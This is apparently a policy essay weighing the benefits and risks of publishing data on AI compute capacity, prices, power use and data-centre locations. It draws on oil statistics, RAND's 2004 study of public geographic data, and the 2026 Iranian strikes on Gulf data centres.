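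Governments and researchers mainly need data on the quantity of compute. If capability depends partly on compute, a sudden increase in one developer's capacity may give early warning of much more capable models. Officials could use that warning to prepare safety tests or strengthen computer security. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that if trends continued, the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It also found that the sites it followed took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction began. An observer who sees construction begin may therefore have at least a year's warning.

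This argument requires data that rental prices cannot replace: each developer's installed hardware, the start dates of new clusters, and the training compute of finished models. Training compute is essential because it shows how much of a developer's capacity goes into one model.

One objection to publishing compute data is that a precise figure can give false confidence. Anthropic's 2026 models mostly used less compute than outsiders had guessed, and OpenAI's o3 scored far better than GPT-4o with almost the same pre-training loss. An official who prepared for a large jump in capability because one company opened a large data centre could be wrong about both the next model's size and its capabilities. Capacity data is more useful for ruling things out. For example, a developer with 20,000 H100s can't complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in a few months.

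Data on hardware capacity has a more practical use in enforcing export controls. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists connects that decision with Khazna's data centre in Ajman, which should have 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site could run about 71,000 H100s. If someone applied to export 150,000 H100s for it, officials would have good reason to ask where the rest were going. They could also ask why the buyer wanted the chips before the building was ready for them.

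The same method works poorly for detecting smuggling. Suppose a country has 500 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 357,000 H100s, and has legally imported 250,000. The difference suggests that it has 107,000 smuggled chips. But if the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the country could have room for anywhere from 255,000 to 500,000 chips. The smuggled total could then be anywhere from 5,000 to 250,000, even before allowing for empty halls and other types of chip. Officials would need to see that whole range to judge whether the export rules were working.

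Companies object that capacity and start dates are trade secrets. A developer that learns when a rival's next cluster opens can bring forward its own release or try to buy the same scarce power connections. This objection is strong against publishing plans but weaker against publishing the training compute of a model already on sale, because competitors have by then learned most of what they want to know from the release.

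Giving the data only to regulators avoids most of this harm, and some laws already work this way. But researchers could not then check the regulators' conclusions. Public checking has some value. Epoch AI could correct its large overestimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips only because Amazon disclosed the total.

Compulsory publication could also reduce private research. SemiAnalysis and SynMax pay for surveys and satellite images because they can sell the results. If official figures replaced their products, outsiders would gain free data but might lose the independent estimates that help them check it.

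### Power, water and public money

People who live near a data centre have the simplest case for publication, because the site affects them directly. They may share its power grid and water supply, breathe the exhaust from its generators, and pay for the tax breaks that attracted the company. A one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, forecasts that data centres will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent now.

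To judge a project, residents need its expected peak demand, annual electricity and water use, generator permits, and the value of any public subsidy. They also need to know who will pay for new power lines if the company leaves early. They can judge the project without the number of chips, the rental price or the customer's name.

Utility data gave outsiders some information about the power supply of xAI's first data centre, in Memphis. In July 2024 the local utility published a satellite image marking two substations for the site, with capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts. In May 2025 it announced that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for another 150. These figures left out the site's gas turbines, and only a specially commissioned flight revealed the unpermitted ones. xAI later removed some of those after complaints.

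This is the best evidence that public data about a site has changed a company's behaviour, but it is only one case. The utility also expected to supply the extra 150 megawatts in autumn 2025, so xAI may have needed fewer turbines by then anyway.

The trade-secret objection is weak for water and power use. Google's water use in The Dalles was private for years, but a city can hardly plan its water supply without such a figure. A site's total power use does help competitors estimate how many chips it has, but they can already make a fair estimate from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. An official figure would mostly help residents who can't afford those images or don't know how to interpret them.

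The objection is stronger while a company is buying land. Even then, the company could withhold its name until the purchase is complete but publish its expected power and water use before officials vote.

Compliance costs depend on the size of the operator and the detail of the report. A data centre's owner already has electricity and water bills, so publishing annual totals should cost very little. Reporting several measures of efficiency takes more work, and the EU requires it even from sites with 500 kilowatts of IT power. A small operator might spend a noticeable part of an employee's time on figures that are unimportant for estimating AI compute. A higher threshold would reduce this burden with little loss for national planning, but people living beside a smaller site could lose useful information.

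### Reassuring or alarming a rival state

Public data could also reduce mistrust between governments. A government that doesn't know how much computing capacity a rival has may assume the worst and build more than it needs. Suppose a government has 10 gigawatts of AI data centres in its country and thinks its rival has between 5 and 20. If reliable data showed that the rival had 9, the government would have less reason to rush to build more.

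The Federation of American Scientists recommends that international organisations use satellite images as one way to verify future AI agreements, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyses images for nuclear inspections. This precedent shows that outsiders can check some promises about buildings, but not whether the knowledge would make governments less fearful.

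Publishing the data reassures a government only if its rival turns out to have less capacity than the government had assumed. If the data in the same example showed that the rival has 18 gigawatts, a government that had hoped for a figure near 5 would probably build faster.

Many American officials already aim for the United States to have the largest AI ecosystem. The CFTC's request for comment describes the country as being in a race for global dominance in AI, and quotes the White House's view that whichever country has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. For a government with this view, news of a rival's new data center campus is a reason to spend more. The fear that publishing capacity figures would speed up the race is therefore plausible, but there is no direct evidence that such figures have changed any government's plans.

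Secrecy would not necessarily slow an AI race, because companies already announce their planned capacity, often years before it is built, to attract investors and customers. Independent data could calm the race by showing how much of that capacity doesn't exist yet.

To reassure a rival, the data would have to cover total national capacity and set a believable limit on what a government could be hiding. Public data does this better for some countries than for others, because researchers find sites more easily where permits are public. China can learn more about American capacity from free sources than Americans can about China's. Large governments have their own spy satellites, so publication would bring them less benefit and less harm. Smaller countries would learn more, and any government could cite public figures in negotiations without revealing what its spies know.

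### What public oil data has achieved

Oil data is a large-scale test of deliberate publication. In the late 1990s energy ministers blamed unstable oil prices partly on poor statistics. Six international organisations responded in April 2001 with a joint data exercise, which became the Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI), according to its *Historical Background*. JODI publishes monthly figures that governments supply on production, consumption, trade and stocks. It opened its database to the public in November 2005.

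Participation grew quickly, from about 70 countries by 2002 (Robertson 2016, *Jodi shines light on the oil market*) to 98 in 2011, but getting good data from them was harder. In a 2011 review for the G20, *Improving the quality, timeliness and reliability of the JODI Database*, the International Energy Agency, the International Energy Forum and the oil exporters' group OPEC assessed reporting in the second half of 2010. They rated 77 countries as good at reporting regularly, 67 as good on completeness and only 55 as good on timeliness, down from 62 six months earlier.

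The IEA, IEF and OPEC said that statistical offices lacked money and had lost trained staff, and that some still gathered figures by fax. Some countries treated their data as confidential, and others had no law requiring oil companies to report. The three organisations asked governments to adopt such laws.

JODI has also covered a shrinking part of the market. Over 20 years, oil demand grew fastest outside the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that supplies much of the data, according to Nigerian NewsDirect's *IEF calls for data transparency from Non-OECD countries to stabilise oil markets*. Outsiders still have to estimate China's oil stocks, the largest in the world. The US energy statistics agency puts them at nearly 1.4 billion barrels, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *China leads global oil stockpiles in 2025* (2026). A voluntary system for compute could have the same gap, since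 the countries whose capacity worries others most may be the least willing to report it.

The effect on prices is much less certain. The IEA's *Joint Organisations Data Initiative* claims that better data can moderate excessive price swings, but doesn't measure how much the JODI database has done so. Nobody knows how unstable prices would have been without it, so the oil price crash in late 2014, nine years after the database opened, doesn't show that it failed.

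Traders also pay attention to other oil data, including inventory figures. *Effect of inventory announcements on crude oil price volatility* (Bu, 2014) found that surprises in the weekly US inventory reports moved oil returns on the day of release. Reacting to news may make a price more accurate, but not necessarily steadier.

Early figures can also mislead. *Real-time Data Inaccuracies Pose Challenges to Gauging the Oil Market* (Lee and Thompson, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2017) suggests that later revisions to global stock estimates may make oil pricing less efficient. Oil & Gas 360's *Global Oil Inventory Data of Dubious Reliability* reports that the first estimates for early 2009 showed a sizeable fall in stocks, but revised figures showed almost no change. Most revisions over the ten years studied confirmed the first estimates. The exceptions included the 2014 crash, when stocks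 grew much more than the first figures had shown.

A similar system for compute would need different definitions:

| Oil statistic | Nearest equivalent for compute |
|---|---|
| Production | New AI chips delivered |
| Consumption | GPU-hours used |
| Imports and exports | AI chips crossing borders, and compute rented from abroad |
| Stocks | Idle chips and chips awaiting installation |

JODI avoids the problem that arose in Denmark because it publishes national quantities and doesn't name companies or their prices. National totals would offer less protection for compute because ownership is concentrated. If one company ran nearly all the AI chips in a small country, the national total would reveal roughly how many that company had. A statistical office could combine the totals for several countries, but then export officials would lose the detail they need.

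Publication delays would also make the figures less accurate. The International Energy Forum's *JODI Oil Update* (2026) for September 2026 used data from July, while the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was disrupting oil supplies. If the installed stock of AI chips grew by 25 percent a quarter, as it may have done in early 2026, a two-month-old figure would be about 14 percent too low when published, though still more accurate than most current estimates of the world's AI compute.

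## Whether public data help adversaries find and attack capacity

Published data about AI compute could help people who want to damage it, steal from it or cut off its supplies. How much the data help depends on what attackers want and what they could learn without the data.

The possible harms fall into four groups. Physical attack destroys or disables a site. Sabotage damages equipment or software from within, often secretly. Espionage is the theft of trained models or business secrets. Economic pressure is applied from a distance, for example when a state stops selling a part that data centres need.

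### What each attacker would gain

States pose the most serious threat. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that consulted 21 experts, concludes that AI data centres are not on track to withstand the most capable state attackers. It names China and Russia as likely adversaries. The study deals mainly with model theft and with tampering with equipment before it reaches the site. Both require access to networks, suppliers or hardware, which chip counts and rental prices do not provide.

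A spy who wants one laboratory's models needs to know where the laboratory runs them. The most useful item in a public record for espionage may therefore be the name of a site's user, which owners often keep secret.

Economic pressure is the one threat for which national totals could be more useful than maps. IAPS warns that data centres depend on some components made in China, which gives an adversary a bottleneck to exploit. A state planning an export ban could use company accounts to see which parts were scarce, and later use rental prices to see whether the ban was working. The advantage is probably small, because a state that controls a part's export already knows how much of it other countries buy.

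Criminal groups mostly want money. The price of a B300 server in China, about $3 million in December 2026, shows them how much the hardware is worth. To steal any, they would also need inside knowledge of guards and deliveries, which public compute data rarely contains.

A lone attacker has no satellites or spies, so a free map adds more to what this person already knows.

| Public data | State | Criminal group | Lone attacker |
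|---|---|---|---|
| National price index | Signs of a shortage | Value of the hardware | Almost nothing |
| Sales totals and company accounts | Dependence on particular suppliers | Little | Almost nothing |
| Permits for one site | Confirmation of size and dates | Address and owner | Address and owner |
| Map joining site, owner, power and date | A quick comparison of many sites | A list of rich owners | A list of the largest sites |

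A public map saves more work for someone surveying every site than for someone looking for just one. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher needs three days to establish the owner, power and start date of one site. Doing this for the 99 sites on Epoch AI's hub would take one person 297 working days, which is more than a year. An intelligence agency can easily spare that person. A lone attacker needs only one site, so the map saves three days, or less if the site is nearby and well known. But the map also lets the lone attacker choose the largest site in the country instead of the nearest one, which could make an attack more harmful.

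### RAND's three questions

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies removed many maps and datasets from their websites in case terrorists used them. The government's mapping intelligence agency then asked RAND to study whether such information really helps attackers. The resulting report, *Mapping the Risks* (2004), proposes three questions, to be asked in this order:

1. Is the information useful for choosing or locating a target, or for planning the attack?
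2. Can an attacker easily get it elsewhere, for instance by looking at the site?
3. Would the security gained by restricting it be worth more than what the public would lose?

The researchers searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that published geographical information. From these they picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive details about important sites. They also collected more than 300 alternative sources from companies, local governments, universities and others.

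RAND's mapping specialists first judged the datasets without considering what attackers need. The team then discussed each dataset with targeting specialists, who rated how useful it would be to an attacker. After this second step, the datasets seemed much less dangerous than they had at first.

| Result | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
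| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The RAND study's main explanation is that attackers are flexible. If they can't find information about one target, they can choose another target or another kind of attack. Information about locations is also abundant. Attackers lack current detail about a site's interior, security and hidden vulnerabilities, so RAND advises agencies to examine that kind of data most closely.

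In *Government Web Secrecy Doesn't Provide Security*, Sean Moulton (2004), an advocate of open government, concluded from the RAND study that the removals had been unnecessary. That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows. RAND found 39 datasets that agencies had withdrawn, including all four that it rated both useful and hard to replace. It thought agencies should reconsider the other 35, but that removing them may have been prudent at the time.

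The ratings are expert opinions that RAND did not test against real attacks. The researchers also couldn't open two of the four most worrying datasets, which by then required passwords.

RAND set aside the new risks that arise from combining individually harmless sources, which is a more important limit for compute data. Its results still give reason for concern about these risks. Of the 70 datasets with at least a low combined score for usefulness and rarity, about 40 percent were tools that compile facts about sites, often for comparison. RAND thought most of these tools could be reproduced with simple analysis of other sources.

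Finding data centers through public records has probably become easier since 2004. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to search permit records, and an attacker could do the same. Taking down a map therefore protects the sites on it less than it once would have.

### Applying the test to compute data

RAND's first question is whether the information would help an attacker. National price indices would not help with a physical attack, because a price of $2.60 per GPU-hour does not show where a data center is. Signs of a shortage could be of some use to a hostile state, but that state can also read several other indices. RAND's second question is whether the information is available elsewhere. Because it is, the Trump administration's order to Kalshi to scrap its AI price tracker is hard to justify on security grounds.

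A price index for one small area would deserve more caution. If compute rental prices in one city doubled in the week after an attack, the attacker could infer that much of the local capacity was out of use.

Sales totals also do little to help anyone find a site. They could help a state judge how badly an export ban would hurt, but chipmakers have to publish their revenue for investors anyway. The public benefits, including better estimates of the world's AI compute, clearly outweigh the risk.

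Permits are more useful to an attacker because they give an address, an owner and some idea of size. They sometimes also reveal information that is hard to find elsewhere, such as the name of a company that has hidden it from the press. But neighbours need permits to judge noise, pollution and demand for water, and anyone who lives nearby can see the building. The reasonable course is to keep permits public and withhold any attached floor plans or security arrangements, since residents rarely need them and they are the scarce details that RAND worried about.

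Maps such as Epoch AI's are the hardest case to judge. Most of the individual facts in them are available elsewhere. Google publishes a directory of its own data centres, and the Federation of American Scientists lists several other directories, including one from a US government laboratory, though it notes that their completeness and accuracy vary. A single map that shows each site's owner, power and cost is more convenient and reliable than these directories, so it gives an attacker some additional help.

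The map also helps the public. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI defended the project by pointing out that insiders have proprietary data that most people lack. The map is the main public check on company claims, such as Musk's statement that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. This benefit is hard to measure. RAND had the same difficulty and found very little research on the value of public access to geographical data.

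The answer may differ between items on the map. Power and dates are essential for estimating compute and reveal little that a visitor to the site couldn't see. The user's name is valuable for estimating one developer's capacity, but it is also the item a spy would most want. Labelled close-up pictures come closest to providing the detail that attackers lack. Most readers need only the estimates that researchers derive from these pictures, but outsiders need the pictures themselves to check the researchers' work.

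### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A third in Bahrain was damaged. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), AWS said a drone had landed near the Bahrain site. The British defence institute RUSI attributes the damage there to debris from a nearby strike.

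Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes caused problems for several large banks, payment companies and a delivery service. It also cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still offline, and Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that some customers had lost data permanently.

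Iran very probably meant to hit the sites in the Emirates. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that Iran's strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and that a data centre is a large target. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted US military work there, and AWS declined to comment. The Guard may have invented this justification afterwards, since AWS says no drone hit the Bahrain site directly.

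RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the US or Israeli military used any of the buildings, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or where they keep each customer's data. It suggests that Iran wanted to harm Gulf states and American companies, to disrupt daily life, and perhaps to learn something about military use. An attacker with those aims needs to know that a building belongs to a famous American company, but has little need to know how many chips are inside.

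A list of further targets supports this reading, because someone trying to destroy as much AI capacity as possible would have chosen very different ones. On 11 March the news agency Tasnim, which has ties to the Revolutionary Guard, published about 30 locations that it called "enemy technology infrastructure", as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* counts 29, including six for IBM. That is more than for Amazon, Microsoft or Google, although IBM isn't one of the large owners of AI compute. The list also included offices, according to RUSI.

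On the same day, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's armed forces. According to CSIS, the strike disrupted soldiers' pay. The building mattered because of the data stored there, and no public source on AI compute records what that data was.

Later Iranian claims are less certain. In early April Iran said it had attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai. The Dubai government's media office called this "fake news", but a day later it confirmed that the authorities had responded to an incident, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*.

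### Did public data guide the attacks?

No published evidence appears to show that Iran used a price index, permit, company account or public map to choose its targets. Tasnim's list appeared ten days after the first strikes, so it can't have guided them. Epoch AI's hub covered only American sites when it opened in November 2025. Epoch AI was looking for sites abroad by the time of the strikes, but its hub concentrates on AI data centres, and the buildings Iran hit ran general cloud services.

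Amazon's secrecy did not protect the sites. The company names the regions where it operates but doesn't usually disclose how many data centres it has, according to AP. Iran still found at least two. It could have used commercial directories, local knowledge, spies or satellite images, and has no reason to reveal which.

The lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to think that public data played no part. A stronger reason is that Iran had other ways to find large buildings. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in a journalism magazine, describes Iran's release of detailed satellite images showing damage to US bases. It also cites reports that Russia gave Iran targeting data and that China supplied images. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for providing Iran with satellite images.

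Iran advertised its ability to see hidden sites in a video released on 3 April, in which it threatened a data centre that OpenAI and its partners were building in Abu Dhabi. The video begins with a blurred satellite view of the desert and then shows the campus clearly at night. Its caption reads "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The video is propaganda and doesn't establish where the pictures came from, but it does show that blurring a site on a public map will not hide it from a government that is looking for it, particularly when the owners have announced the project.

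All of this concerns a state at war, so the Gulf strikes provide almost no evidence about how a lone attacker or a criminal group would choose a data centre.

### Limits on satellite images

The war also led to unusually broad limits on commercial satellite images. On 6 March, Planet Labs, an American company that photographs most of the Earth's land every day, began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran. On 4 April it stopped supplying images of the region indefinitely, except for those it decided to release case by case.

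Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet told customers the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same. Compliance was voluntary. American companies need a government licence that allows officials to order such a halt, but the government has never formally used that power. Vantor, another large American provider, also limited access but told CJR that it had received no explicit request.

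According to CJR, there was no evidence by May that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Journalists could still buy pictures from the European company Airbus and use free ones from European public satellites, and an attacker with a modest budget could have done the same. But the limits may have made recent pictures slower or more expensive to get, and they may have mattered more to groups without Russian or Chinese support.

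The public lost a way to check official statements. The Washington Post had to work from Iranian images, which it compared with older Planet pictures and lower-resolution European ones. It found 217 damaged or destroyed structures on US military sites, many more than the US government had acknowledged. The same limits on satellite imagery would make it harder to check a Gulf company's claims about a new data centre, such as Khazna's in Ajman.

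Delaying the release of commercial images does little to hide data centres, because an image of a finished building remains a good guide to its location for years. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation, told CJR that adversaries shouldn't have commercial images for targeting but that a two-week delay solves this problem. That is persuasive for troops, ships and aircraft, which will have moved by then. For data centres, a delay can still keep an attacker from learning quickly how much damage a strike has done.

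### The case for less detail, and the reply

People responsible for security tend to want as little published as possible. RAND found that many federal and state security managers held this view and sometimes favoured restrictions that would not improve security. They feared that the public would lose confidence if attackers seemed to have easy access to information. This is a poor reason to restrict data because embarrassment is not a security risk.

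A better reason for caution is that wrongly publishing a detail could do much more harm than wrongly withholding it. If a publisher leaves out the name of a site's user, researchers will estimate one developer's capacity somewhat less accurately. If the name helps someone damage the site, the damage could cost billions of dollars, and people could die. Caution is most valuable before the first publication because the publisher can't take the information back. Others will have copied it, and the building will stay where it is.

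The usual reply is that large data centres are impossible to hide from capable states, and Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told AP that these massive facilities are hard to hide. The Gulf strikes are consistent with this, but the Federation of American Scientists cautioned that a state with only pictures may still miss a large site. Public announcements and permits could save such a state some searching. The strongest states would probably find the sites through spies, suppliers or intercepted messages, so public information might help a middling state more.

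Secrecy can also put civilians at risk. Under the laws of war, a military may, under certain conditions, attack a data centre that serves enemy forces, but not one that serves only civilians. RUSI points out that an attacker can't reliably tell the two apart when cloud companies keep their customers and workloads private. In principle, a company could protect a civilian site by disclosing that no military uses it.

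This would be hard in practice. Cloud companies move work between buildings, so a true statement might become false within a month. Attackers might not believe the statement, and every site without one would look like a military target.

### Vulnerability as a deterrent

Some strategists think that a degree of vulnerability makes the world safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state trying to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. States that expect this response have little reason to seek dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

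A simple example shows how visibility affects the argument. Suppose that success would be worth 60 to a state, that losing the data centre would cost it 30, and that p is the chance that a rival finds and disables the project in time:

expected gain = (1 − p) × 60 − p × 30 = 60 − 90p

The gain is positive whenever p is below two-thirds. Hiding the site, defending it or dividing the work among many sites lowers p and weakens the deterrent. On this theory, anything that helps rivals find the project strengthens the deterrent, so publishing the location of very large sites could be stabilising.

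Public maps would be of limited help to a rival planning an attack, because the rival needs to know which site is running the dangerous project, and neither a map nor a satellite image can show that. A rival that guessed wrong might destroy a data centre that served banks and hospitals, and start a war without stopping the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour more transparency between rivals partly to avoid such mistakes, and they suggest building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

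The Gulf war provides only indirect evidence. Iran's April video threatened a vulnerable AI site, but to deter the United States from attacking Iranian civilian infrastructure, not to stop an AI project. Mohammed Soliman argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026) that Iran designed the March strikes to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans, and that this failed. If he is right, damage to a few sites may not make a determined country give up. But the strikes hit ordinary cloud buildings, so they are a poor test of a theory about attempts at dominance.

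Emily Harding, who heads the CSIS programme on intelligence and technology, draws the opposite conclusion from the war. She wants the United States to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country. She would leave the list of protected companies vague and respond to the first attack with decisive force. Her policy would protect data centres by threatening retaliation, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on data centres remaining open to attack, and a government could hardly promise both. Publishing locations matters less for deterrence under Harding's policy, because protection depends on American power rather than on who knows where the data centres are.

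### Safer forms of publication

Publishers can reduce the risk by delaying the release of facts that soon go out of date, such as when chips will arrive or how badly an attack has damaged a site. However, delay makes totals less accurate. At the growth rate of early 2026, a total published six months late could be 36 percent too low.

Regional totals hide individual sites only if the region contains enough of them. Statistical offices also have to stop companies from working out each other's figures. Suppose three operators have 70, 25 and 5 units of capacity, and an office publishes the total of 100. The second operator can subtract its own 25 and learn that the largest has at most 75 units, which is only 5 more than it actually has.

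A common rule in official statistics prevents this by looking at everyone except the two largest contributors:

publish only if total − largest − second largest ≥ p percent of largest

With p set at 10 percent, the smaller operators would need at least 7 units between them. They have 5, so the office withholds the total. It could instead merge the region with a neighbour where two other companies have 40 and 20 units. The combined total is 160 units, of which the two largest operators have 70 and 40. That leaves 50 for the others, more than the 7 required, so the office can publish the combined total.

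Withholding one number may not be enough. If the national total is 500 and the other regions add up to 400, anyone can work out that the missing region has 100. The office would have to withhold at least one other region's number. It must also count operators by company instead of by building, or one company with three sites would look like three operators.

The rule protects companies from competitors more than it protects buildings from attackers. It can't stop someone from photographing the largest operator's site and estimating its power. Data for merged regions don't give a lone attacker an address, but they also give residents no information about the site next door, so they can't replace local permits.

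Restricted access is a compromise between publication and secrecy. RAND describes several American precedents. The Environmental Protection Agency did not put its worst-case accident studies for chemical plants online, but let people read them in reading rooms. People seeking the locations of archaeological sites had to identify themselves, give a reason and agree not to pass the information on.

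A compute database could work similarly. Vetted researchers could study individual sites and publish regional results, and a record of who had viewed each site's data would discourage misuse. But someone would have to decide who qualifies, and a local newspaper or residents' group might not. Confidentiality agreements have already kept people in places such as Pima County from learning who would use a data centre near them.

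The most sensitive facts, such as a site's users and its security failures, are better suited to confidential reports to government. Most AI companies don't have to report security incidents, and IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone. RUSI says that most governments don't know in detail which critical services depend on which cloud sites. Without knowing this, they can't decide which buildings most need protection.

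Confidential reporting also creates a risk. A government file linking every site to its users, defences and past failures would be far more useful to a foreign spy than any public map, and IAPS warns that attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Officials can limit the harm by storing locations separately from users and by collecting only what they will use. For example, an agency does not need floor plans to calculate a national total of AI compute.
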